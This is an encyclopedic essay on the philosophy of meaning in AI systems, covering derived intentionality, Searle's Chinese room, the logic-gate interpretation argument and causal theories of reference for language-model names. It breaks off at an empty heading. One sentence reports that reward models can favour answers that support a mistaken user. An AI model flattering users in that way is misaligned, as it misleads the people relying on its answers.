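# Whether the meaning in an AI system is separate from the meaning of the people who build, deploy and run it

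## What it would mean for machine meaning to be separate

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system sorts photographs into cats and dogs or answers a question about train times, people take its output to be about the animals or the trains. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whose meaning that is. Some hold that it belongs to the people who build, run and use the system. Others hold that a trained system can have meanings it does not owe to anyone, or that people and machines make meaning together. The dispute is older than today's chatbots, and it bears on whether a system counts as an agent and who is responsible for its output.

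Meaning-making is the broadest term in the dispute. It covers producing or interpreting something so that it is about something else or counts as significant. A woman makes meaning when she writes "milk" on a shopping list, and so does her son when he reads it. A family also makes meaning when it keeps a chipped mug because a grandfather drank from it, although the mug is not about him in the way the list is about milk.

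### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives everyday examples: a name is about its bearer, a belief about the weather in South Bend is about a city in Indiana, a blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. The name "Zeus" also counts, since it purports to be about someone even though Zeus doesn't exist. The *content* of a word, state or output is what it is about or says. Two phrases can pick out the same things and still differ in content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of exactly the same animals but have different meanings. Intentions are only one kind of mental state that has intentionality; beliefs, hopes and fears are others.

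According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, the sentences in a book have *derived* intentionality, because the book has no mind and its sentences get their aboutness from the minds of the author and readers. A road sign likewise warns of a bend only because a highway authority chose what its shape would mean and drivers learned it. A driver's thought that there is a bend ahead seems different, because nobody has to read the thought or assign it a meaning before it can be about the bend. Aboutness that doesn't derive from the aboutness of something else is *original* intentionality.

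Speaks describes a well-known attempt, due largely to the philosopher Paul Grice, to trace the derived kind back to the original kind. First, what a speaker means on an occasion depends on her communicative intention, which is her aim to get a hearer to believe something by recognising that aim. Second, what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers there mean, or would mean, by it. If both steps hold, the meaning of words depends on the aboutness of thoughts.

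Philosophers dispute whether even thoughts have original intentionality. Daniel Dennett has called it a myth, and Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), reply that his arguments fail for the contents of thoughts. Definitions also differ. Speaks requires only that original intentionality not be explicable through other things that have intentionality. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models, calls it intrinsic intentionality and describes it as having meaning for the subject who entertains the state. A machine with no inner life would certainly fail to meet this second definition, though it might conceivably meet Speaks's.

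### A sentence from a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model from a technology company and uses it to build a chatbot for patients who have gone home with a prescription. A patient types in the name of her medicine and asks how to take it. The chatbot writes, "Take the tablet with food."

The sentence's meaning could come from any of five sources, from several at once, or from none, if the sentence only looks meaningful. The company's engineers built and trained the model, but perhaps none of them has ever heard of this drug. The hospital wanted its patients to get safe advice, but nobody on its staff wrote or checked the sentence. Pharmacists, leaflet writers and people on internet forums wrote the text from which the model learned to put such words together, but none of them had this patient in mind. The model produced the sentence, and the patient reads it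 and goes to find some bread.

What a sentence means can differ from what someone means by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026) give an example in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. A doctor wants Mary to have her medication at six o'clock. He thinks she is in Room 9, but she has swapped rooms with Jane. He also thinks it is four o'clock, because his watch stopped an hour ago. He points at the room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The nurse gives Jane the drug at seven, and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. The doctor's words conveyed a different patient and time from the ones he had in mind. For the chatbot, whether the sentence "Take the tablet with food" has its ordinary meaning is likewise a separate question from whether the model means anything by it.

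### Where people put meaning into a system

The hospital's sentence would be less puzzling if it came from an older kind of program. Suppose a pharmacist lists the drugs that irritate an empty stomach, and a programmer writes a rule: if the drug is on the list, print "Take the tablet with food." People have then decided every link between the drug and the sentence. Stone and Stojnić place form letters, railway station displays and programs that turn weather simulations into written forecasts in this class, and report the conventional view that such text gets its meaning from the system's design. (Small puzzles remain, since the "you" in a bank's letter refers to a customer the letter's designers never met.) *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) makes a similar point about Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could sense a room, interpret sentences about it, plan and move. Its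 programmers had mapped by hand how its symbols connected to the things around it.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) contrasts Deep Blue, a chess computer that ran on hand-crafted rules, with supervised learning, in which developers train a model to learn rules from examples that people have labelled. For example, people might label thousands of photographs "cat" or "dog". The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Whenever the network gives the wrong label, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. People supplied the labels, but the features the network uses to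 tell cats from dogs came from training, and people may not know what those features are.

Labels are conventions. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, give the simple example of a database in which 0 stands for "male" and 1 for "female". The digits represent gender only as long as people agree that they do, and some programmers would want more values for people who are neither.

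A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers collect an enormous amount of writing from the internet, filter out duplicates and some harmful material, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "Take the tablet with food", and treat each word as one token. If the network, given the first four words, assigned "food" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). If it assigned 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The software adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months.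 The penalty does not measure whether the text is true or how the tablet affects the stomach. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions the way its developers want.

Developers then train the base model further towards the answers they want. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it chosen examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Software then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly. Stone and Stojnić point out that a reward model reflects the pooled preferences of hired raters, regardless of what the current user thinks, and that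 raters often prefer an answer that supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user.

People contribute more after training ends. The hospital writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every conversation. It might require plain language and an emergency telephone number. The hospital can also have the software fetch passages from its own drug leaflets for the model to paraphrase. The patient supplies the question, and without it "the tablet" would not refer to any particular tablet. The model produces the reply one token at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it computes, and the patient then interprets the reply.

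People's purposes and words enter at every stage, but nobody chose the sentence. Stone and Stojnić draw this contrast with older programs. They say that engineers design the chatbot but do not in any transparent way design the form and content of what it writes. For this reason, the question of whether machine meaning is separate, which had seemed settled when the example was a form letter, is open again with the new systems.

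### What counts as the system

People use "AI system" to mean two things, as Johnson and Verdicchio show. One is a *computational artefact*: algorithms, programs, computers and robots. The other is a *sociotechnical system*, which includes the artefact and the people who design it, supply its data and act on its output. Their example is a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The advertisers had worded it to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network that showed it sold advertising space to the highest bidders, and showing an advertisement to a woman cost more because companies with products to sell prized young women as customers. Someone who looks only at the artefact will search the code for the bias, but the code, the auction and the advertisers' budgets together produced the result.

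In the hospital's case, the artefact is the trained network plus the software around it, including the system prompt and the web page. The sociotechnical system also includes the staff and the patient, so its meaning cannot be wholly separate from theirs. Whether machine meaning is separate from people's is therefore an open question only for the artefact.

### Origin, constitution and content

Even once we settle which artefact we are talking about, "separate" can mean more than one thing. Horst's *Symbols, Computation* (2012) found a similar ambiguity in the word "derived". The philosophers John Searle and Kenneth Sayre had both argued that symbols in a computer have only derived meaning, which Sayre traced to interpretations that programmers and users impose. Horst points out that this could be a claim about causes or about what it is to have a meaning at all. In the causal sense, a thing's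 meaning is derived if it has that meaning at least partly because something else has the same meaning. Horst explains the other sense with Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". Calling fish healthy is a roundabout way of saying that eating it is good for people's bodies. Calling a symbol in a computer meaningful might likewise be a roundabout way of talking about the people who use it.

The first claim concerns the **origin question** of whether the machine's meaning came from people. The second concerns the **constitution question** of whether that meaning still depends on what people intend or read. Horst's distinction leaves open a third, the **content question** of whether the machine means the same thing as people do.

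The three answers can differ. A small girl picks up the word "aunt" from her family and takes it to apply to any woman who visits with presents. Her meaning is not separate in origin, because she got the word from them. It is separate in constitution, at least on the ordinary view of thoughts, because her thought about her aunt is still about her aunt when the rest of the family is asleep or has forgotten the conversation. It is also separate in content, because she means something that they do not. Externalists, however, hold that content depends partly on causal and social history outside the head, and some of them would say that her word already means what her family's does and that she is simply wrong about aunts. When she later learns to use the word as everybody else does, its content is no longer separate, but the other two answers stay the same. A road sign's meaning is not separate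 in constitution, because the sign would mean nothing if every driver and official forgot the convention.

For "Take the tablet with food", the origin question has the easiest partial answer, because the English words came from people. The constitution question is whether the string would still mean anything with no hospital behind it and no patient to read it. The content question is whether the model's internal handling of "food" is about food at all and, if so, whether it means what the patient means by the word.

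### The main positions

Searle and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon hold that a program carries only the intentions of the people who make and use it. Stone and Stojnić, among others, think that a language model's sentences have their ordinary meanings, which come from the conventions of human language whether or not there is a mind behind the output. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a sentence means something on a given occasion only if its speaker has the right kind of intentions, and that language models' sentences mean nothing because the models have no such intentions. Gabriel and Ghazavi draw from Dennett the view that training gives a system meanings of its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about the world because the model produces them by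 exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. Johnson and Verdicchio, and in a different way the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, hold that people and machines create new meaning together.

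## The view that programs only carry their makers' intentions

Terrence Deacon states plainly that a computer's meaning always belongs to some person. In *Incomplete Nature* (2012), he calls today's computers "conduits through which people (programmers) express themselves", which implies that they add no meaning of their own. On this view, when an older kind of hospital program printed "Take the tablet with food" for every drug on a list, the pharmacist was using it to advise patients she would never meet. A station manager likewise uses a recorded announcement to warn passengers about the gap when he is away. Hayles (2019) quotes Deacon's remark in *Can Computers Create Meanings?* to dispute it, because she thinks that people and machines make meaning together.

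Deacon bases his argument on constraints, which limit what a process can do, as a dam limits where water can go. He holds that living things produce the constraints that keep them alive, and that signs first arose from this self-maintenance. A computer only passes on constraints that someone has imposed on it. The pharmacist decides that the sentence may follow the names of some drugs and not others, and the machine carries that restriction from the keyboard to the chip and on to the printer. Deacon concludes that "computation" is only a description that people apply to the physical events.

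Wendy Wheeler, who like Deacon writes about signs in living things, makes a related point in a footnote to *Expecting the Earth* (2016), which Hayles also quotes. She writes that people can program a computer to "notice" relations, but that without a programme from a human being it is "just an inert collection of metal, plastic and silicone". This is true, but it answers only the origin question. A child who had never heard anyone speak would have no words either, yet nobody concludes that a child who has learned to talk expresses only what her parents mean. Deacon and Wheeler still need a reason to think that the symbols in a running machine cannot mean anything unless people mean something by them, and John Searle offered two.

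### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, disputed some researchers' claim that a program like the one built by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understood stories. The Yale program answered questions about stories it was given. If a story described a man who stormed out of a restaurant without paying after his hamburger arrived burnt, the program could reply that he had not eaten the hamburger, although this detail was not in the story.

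Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back when he receives certain other shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the shapes he returns answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he still doesn't understand a word. Schank's computer, Searle argued, has nothing that he lacks in the room. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, compressed the argument into a few lines, which come to this:

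1. A program is purely formal: it specifies what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols according to their shapes is not by itself enough to give them content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

Almost all of the dispute is over the third premise. According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender can say that the man now contains a second system, which understands Chinese although he does not. Searle replied that this second system knows only that "squiggle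 squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides disagree about whether it knows more than that, so Searle's last reply will persuade only people who already accept the third premise.

According to the *robot reply*, the room fails because it is cut off from the world. If the program were put in a robot with a camera and legs, its symbols would have causal links to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera only sends the man more symbols, and that he has no idea that some of the symbols he hands back move the robot's legs. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree with Searle and cite a real robot that researchers controlled with a culture of living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but the robot gave no evidence of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto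 attribute this to the lack of a whole organism's metabolism. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a dish of neurons also lacks a rat's eyes, its upbringing and most of its brain.

If the Chinese room argument works, it shows that the program gives a computer's symbols no meaning, but not that the symbols carry people's meanings. Searle made that further claim when he explained why people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He wrote that tools are extensions of our purposes and that in artefacts "we extend our own intentionality". In a later article that the MIT Open Learning Library reproduces, he added that a program's symbols can stand for whatever the programmer or user wants.

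### One gate, two computations

In the Chinese room, Searle took it for granted that a computer handles symbols. By 1990 he had come to doubt even that. The first argument had shown that meaning is not intrinsic to symbols, he explained in The New York Review of Books, and the new one was meant to show that symbols are not intrinsic to physics. Searle's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A process is a computation only if it manipulates symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
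2. No physical feature makes something a symbol. A voltage, a cog or a pigeon trained to peck is a 0 or a 1 only if someone treats it as one.
3. Therefore, a physical process counts as a computation only under an interpretation.
4. Therefore, nobody could discover from a thing's physics alone that it is a computer.

Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. An engineer can make a carburettor out of brass or steel but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to have a certain physical effect. A computer could in principle be made of pigeons, because it only needs something that people can treat as 0s and 1s.

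Bishop and Nasuto illustrate the argument with an example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. In the example, an electronic gate has two inputs and puts out 5 volts only when both are at 5 volts. If an engineer reads 5 volts as 1 and 0 volts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If she reads 5 volts as 0 and 0 volts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR.

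| Voltages in | Voltage out | 5 V read as 1 (AND) | 5 V read as 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a carmaker connects the gate to the two front seat belts, each of which sends 5 volts when fastened. One engineer takes 1 to mean "fastened" and says the gate detects whether the driver *and* the passenger have their belts on. Her colleague takes 1 to mean "unfastened" and says it detects whether the driver *or* the passenger has left theirs unfastened. Neither is wrong, and no measurement of the gate would favour one description over the other.

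The example also shows that the interpreter has little freedom. The two engineers agree about when the warning light will come on, and neither could read the gate as computing "exclusive or". That function gives 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so each output appears in two of the four rows of its truth table. The gate gives one voltage in three rows and the other in only one, and relabelling can't change this as long as each voltage on a wire keeps a single reading. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer readings fit as a circuit grows more complex, but point out that someone always has to choose which voltage counts as 1.

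Searle had made a much bolder claim. He said the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation, which required the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. But he didn't think this would help, because somebody would still have to treat the states as symbols. The gate is therefore a better example than the wall, since it doesn't depend on a loose definition of computation.

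### Users and mapmakers

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), looked for the meaning of a computation in what people do with it. As Bishop and Nasuto report, they regarded computers as tools that express the intentions and commitments of designers and users. They described programs called display hacks, which treated the contents of a computer's memory as positions on a screen and produced regular patterns that the programmer had neither planned nor expected. One made circular figures, so a viewer could well say that it was drawing a circle, although the idea of a circle had played no part in its design. In Bishop's own example, a chess program controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, and the piece on each square sets the colour of a lamp. Whether the program is playing chess or lighting a room depends on what people use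 it for.

The display hack poses a problem for Deacon because no programmer was expressing a circle. If the pattern means a circle, the viewer supplies that meaning. It is easier to defend the broader view that meaning always comes from some person's intention or reading, whether or not that person is the programmer.

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), by Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, begins from the standard definition of running a program. A machine runs a program if there is a mapping *f* from the machine's physical states to the program's abstract states such that, whenever the machine goes from physical state *p* to *p′*, the program's rules lead from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*p′*). In a car's seat-belt circuit, for example, *f* might map "both wires at 5 volts" to "both belts fastened". Lerchner argues that *f* exists only in the mind of a *mapmaker*, a living agent who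 has experiences, forms concepts from them and assigns physical tokens to those concepts. The abstraction fallacy is the mistake of treating the mapmaker's description as a process that goes on in the machine by itself.

Lerchner distinguishes discretisation from *alphabetisation*, which a critic might confuse. Discretisation is a transistor settling at a stable voltage, which happens whether or not anyone is looking. Alphabetisation is assigning that voltage to a symbol from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, which he says only a mapmaker can do. He imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key someone applies, the same series could be a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of share prices.

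He also argues that meaning does no work in a computer. A gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbol referred to nothing. But a neuron also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, so this doesn't yet separate computers from brains. Lerchner separates them by claiming that an organism's concepts are physical states that it has formed out of experience. His case for the mapmaker therefore depends on a claim about consciousness. (PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he does not present the findings as his employer's.)

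### Whether the mechanism fixes the computation

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski think that a computation can be as much a physical fact as the pumping of a heart. In Piccinini's account, a computer manipulates digits, which are physical states that the machine's own organisation distinguishes, whatever they represent. Its circuits respond in one way to 5 volts and in another to 0. Hayles describes how a 5-volt signal can fade to 4.7 volts and how the electronics then restore it to 5, which happens without anyone having to count 4.7 as 5. For living things, Miłkowski appeals to natural selection. A mechanism has its function because of what it contributes to the organism's survival, without an engineer having to assign it.

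Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that do something useful, but that this does not settle how to divide their activity into inputs, outputs and symbols. Suppose a nerve cell in a frog fires only when two others fire. The frog catches just as many flies whether a biologist counts firing as 1 and calls the cell an AND gate, or counts silence as 1 and calls it an OR gate. This is a good reply to the claim that the mechanism makes the cell an AND gate rather than an OR gate. But Piccinini's side could give up that claim and say that the mechanism fixes what the two readings share, which is that one of the four combinations of inputs gives a different output from the other three.

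Bishop and Nasuto also argue that when two different machines perform the same computation, they belong to the same type, and because a type is an abstraction, a mapmaker must decide which machines belong to it. They use this argument against the researcher Kanai too, whose slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." But the same reasoning would make pumping depend on a mapmaker. Hearts and bicycle pumps are also different things of one type, and people decide what to call a pump, but hearts would circulate blood even if nobody did. Searle himself said that whether hearts pump is a plain matter of fact.

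The mechanists' reply therefore seriously weakens the argument from the gate, but it does not show that machine meaning is separate from people's. Piccinini defines computation without mentioning what the digits represent. Even if he is right, the mechanism determines only that the gate treats 5 volts differently from 0, not that 5 volts means a fastened seat belt. A lift manufacturer could use an identical gate to check whether two doors are shut. The reply also does not affect the Chinese room argument, because Searle granted in that argument that the man was handling symbols.

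### Being conscious and being about something

These writers address different questions. Searle asked in 1980 whether a programmed computer understands anything, which is a question about intentionality. Lerchner, like Bishop and Nasuto, mainly asks whether it could be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be the machine. A machine might understand things without being conscious.

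Lerchner partly accepts this. The *symbol grounding problem* is the problem of explaining how symbols connect to things in the world, and not just to other symbols as in a dictionary. Lerchner agrees that a robot with sensors and limbs solves the part of this problem that concerns reference. But he says the robot has no experience, so the symbols mean nothing to the robot itself. Searle, writing earlier, did not grant even reference, because he denied that the robot in his example had any intentional states, meaning states that are about something.

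Lerchner's step from the absence of experience to the absence of concepts relies on a further premise, that nothing can have the concept of redness without experiences of red to tie its instances together. In his view, when software groups the red things in a set of data, the group is only a "compressed address" in a mathematical space. But a woman who has been blind from birth can correctly tell a friend that her new coat is red. Her case makes it doubtful that each concept needs its own matching experience. It doesn't prove that a machine with no experience could use the word as she does, because she has many other experiences and learned the word from people who can see.

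Bishop and Nasuto argue that hunger matters to a living body because the body has to keep itself alive, and that nothing matters to a robot in this way. Their argument bears more on whether anything matters to a machine than on whether its states are about anything. A smoke alarm's noise is about smoke even though the alarm has nothing at stake in a fire. That aboutness is derived, and whether a machine could have the original kind without a stake in its own survival is a separate question.

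Even if a program is not enough for meaning, a machine running it might still have meaning. The philosopher Ron Chrisley, whose objection Bishop and Nasuto discuss, compares computation to a McLaren racing car. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, which also takes skill and a good pit crew, but plenty of people have won in one. Computation might likewise be one of several conditions that together suffice for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes would then be wholly responsible for consciousness, and "computation" would just be a label for some of them. Chrisley's point is harder to dismiss when applied to meaning. Searle concluded that a program is not enough *by itself*, but a running program always comes with a particular machine, history and use.

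### When nobody writes the rules

Deacon published his remark in 2012, and Searle's first target was a program that people had written by hand. Developers now train networks, which learn rules from data. Searle's thought experiment also covers trained networks, because he allowed the man "any formal program you like". With enough paper and time, the man could do a language model's multiplications by hand and copy out the resulting Chinese without understanding any more of it than before. Training therefore doesn't change the arguments for or against the third premise.

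The argument from the gate also applies to trained networks, but to a lesser extent. Lerchner points out that even networks that people describe as continuous run on numbers in a fixed digital format, which engineers chose. Convention therefore determines that a certain row of bits stands for 0.37, but not that a value of 0.37 deep inside a photo sorter has anything to do with whiskers. Lerchner says that mapmakers design a program's rules from the top down to follow the relations between their own concepts. That describes the pharmacist's rule about tablets well and a trained network badly. If the network has come to respond to whiskers without anyone noticing, then on his account that response is about nothing until a researcher finds and labels it. The gate example gives no reason to reject the view that the response was about whiskers all along, because the engineers supplied the gate's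 readings themselves.

Machine learning is the strongest challenge to the claim that computers are only conduits for their makers' intentions. A defender can reply that people's intentions now enter at a higher level. Luka Zurkic, in Daily Philosophy's *Meaning Without Experience*, argues that every AI system inherits its purpose from the developers who choose its data and targets, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use its output. This fairly describes where the hospital chatbot's purpose came from, but a purpose can be too general to determine what a particular sentence means. The engineers and the hospital would have had exactly the same intentions if the chatbot had instead written "Take the tablet on an empty stomach".

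People can still give a meaning to something nobody intended. Lottery organisers intend the machine to pick a number, but none of them intends it to pick 27. If ball 27 comes out, it means the holder of ticket 27 has won, because the organisers announced in advance what each result would mean. The rules of English might likewise give "Take the tablet with food" a meaning even if nobody intended that sentence.

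## The view that a language model's words inherit their meaning from people

Several philosophers think that when a chatbot writes "Take the tablet with food", the sentence gets its meaning from people, even though nobody set that meaning in advance the way lottery organisers do for their numbers. They disagree about whether those people are the ones who wrote the training text, the engineers who designed the system, or the speakers of English, including the patient using the chatbot.

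These philosophers do agree that marks made by accident have no meaning of their own. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician, although a passer-by could read them as if they did. A language model, like the ants, may have no intention of saying anything, so anyone who thinks its sentences are meaningful must find something else that it has and the ants lack.

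Most of the argument is about names. A name *refers* when it picks out a particular person or thing, so it is fairly clear what a name must do to be meaningful. The dispute is over whether the words in a model's output refer, not whether the model itself does.

### Copies and new sentences

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a cultural technology that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have already written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea into a position they call *bibliotechnism*, adding the claim that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. They defend the position in detail but end up doubting it because models can invent names for new things.

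An inscription has *basic* meaning if an agent (something with beliefs, desires and intentions) produced it directly. Any other meaningful inscription has *derivative* meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet and has basic meaning. The same word in a printed copy of her biography also refers to him, but its meaning is derivative because a causal chain connects it to what she wrote. Nobody has to supervise the chain. If a page blew into a faulty photocopier and the machine ran off copies, the name on those copies would still refer to the poet.

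Unlike a photocopier, though, a language model constantly produces new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through simpler programs. One such program picks single words at random from the training text and prints them in a row. Each word is a copy and keeps its reference, but the row is nearly always gibberish. If it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the sentence as a whole meaningless, because the words came together only by luck.

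Another program takes a sentence someone wrote and replaces each name with a random one from the training text. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but Lederman and Mahowald judge it meaningful. The program reliably keeps the original sentence's grammatical structure, so the new sentence inherits its structure as well as its words.

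A language model has to pass on more than grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and still means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald propose that it passes on *intelligibility*. A string of words is intelligible in English if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. They offer a rough test, which they admit is not exact, for whether a program passes on a property of its training text:

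1. If the training text had the property, the output would reliably have it too.
2. If the training text lacked the property, the output would reliably lack it.

Language models' words seem to inherit their meaning from the people whose text the models learned from. The models learn from intelligible text and nearly always produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. A model's sentence "Take the tablet with food" would therefore have derivative meaning even if no pharmacist had ever written that exact sentence.

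It is less clear how the chatbot's words are copies. The random-word program can fetch one particular "tablet" from the training text. A neural network has only its weights, and no single "tablet" is the original of the one the patient reads. Lederman and Mahowald think that the low-level mechanism doesn't matter, because a photocopier responds to ink rather than words, yet its copies are still meaningful. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves open which originals count, since "tablet" in the training text sometimes means a pill, sometimes a computer and sometimes a slab of clay.

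### Chains of naming

The philosopher Saul Kripke had already used causal chains to explain how people refer to someone they have never met. He rejected an older theory, that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it, because speakers often have no description that fits only one person. He imagined parents who name their baby Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends. Other people meet him, and the name spreads. Years later, a man who heard the name in the marketplace knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann. The man still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because it reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to the baby.

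To continue a name's chain, a speaker who hears the name must intend to use it for whoever the previous speaker was using it for. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain.

This condition seems to exclude anything without intentions. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have none and argues that their names refer anyway. He holds that the intention matters only because it keeps use of the name continuous, and that a person needs it only when first learning the name. Afterwards people use names more or less automatically, and it is enough that they don't decide to use them differently. A language model's design replaces the initial intention, because its makers built it to go on using words as the training text uses them. A system that can't form intentions also can't decide to depart from that use.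 Koch notes that this is true of today's models but not of all AI, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

Koch extends the argument to words such as "water", "tiger" and "money". People can introduce such a word by pointing at samples and then pass it on as they pass on a name. In terms of the three questions about separateness, he concludes that when a model uses these words, their reference comes from people and is the same as when people use them. It doesn't depend on how the current reader interprets them, because the words' history was in place before the patient opened the web page.

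### Texts as data

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel C. Wheeler III (2025) argues that Koch has misunderstood training. A person who hears "Feynman" in a sentence takes it as somebody's name for someone, while the training software uses the sentence only as data about which words tend to follow which. Wheeler compares this with counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The count would be the same whether or not Kant and A. J. Ayer had meant anything by what they wrote.

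Wheeler also asked ChatGPT about this and cites its replies in support, but the exchanges in his appendix are mixed. Some describe training as learning statistical patterns, while another says the model's words inherit their reference from human sources. Wheeler grants that ChatGPT can't introspect, so its replies add little to the published descriptions of training.

The comparison with counting is weakened by how much a model's training depends on what the texts are about. People wrote "physicist" and "diagram" near Feynman's name because of what he did, so what a model learns about the words around "Feynman" depends on him far more than a tally of "and" depends on Kant's subject. One version of Koch's argument fits this well. It draws on Gareth Evans's view that a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Koch suggests that in a language model,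 the counterpart of this information is the stored data about which words surround the name. If so, the name would still refer to Feynman even if training treated texts purely as data.

### What the designers intended

Wheeler thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false because of what its designers intended. He begins with a simpler case. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and each gets an automatic "Message for SAMUEL" from Bank of America about shopping for a car. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, yet each message refers to only one of them. When Wheeler filled in the bank's form, he meant himself, and the bank's computer handled everything after that. The bank and its customers share a standing intention that the names in such messages refer to particular customers, and it holds even when nobody is thinking about it.

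Wheeler says that the names ChatGPT produces, such as "Feynman", lack even the remote kind of intention that comes from someone filling in a form. He relies instead on a broader intention: ChatGPT's designers meant it to produce true sentences that answer people's questions, and they largely succeeded. He compares this to his thermostat, which displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat intends nothing, but its makers designed it to state the temperature, and when it works, the sentence it displays is true. Wheeler borrows Ruth Millikan's term *proper function* for what such a thing is supposed to do. He thinks that a model treats names much as the theory before Kripke did, by connecting each name to whoever fits a detailed set of descriptions.

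On this account, whether a model's words have meaning still depends on its history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact duplicate of him. He held that the duplicate would mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them from anyone. Wheeler imagines a language model created by a similar accident. It could print the same sentences as the real model, but they would not be truths.

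The accidental duplicate lacks both the training on human writing and the designers. Wheeler thinks that a real model needs both, but the example can't show this, since lacking either one might be enough to leave the duplicate's words without meaning. A better test would keep the training on human writing but remove the designers' aim. Lederman and Mahowald come close to this when they discuss how newly invented names could get their reference. In their example, Team A builds a language model to measure how probable sentences are, for use in other software, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. They find it odd to conclude that only Team B's model produces meaningful text. Wheeler could answer that whoever gets Team A's model to write sentences gives it a new purpose, as people do when they use a brick as a doorstop. But then the relevant intention would be the user's rather than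 the designers'.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière instead trace the meaning of a model's words to the people whose ratings align the model with human goals. Lederman and Mahowald object that a model also writes apparently meaningful text before anyone has rated its answers.

### What the words mean in English

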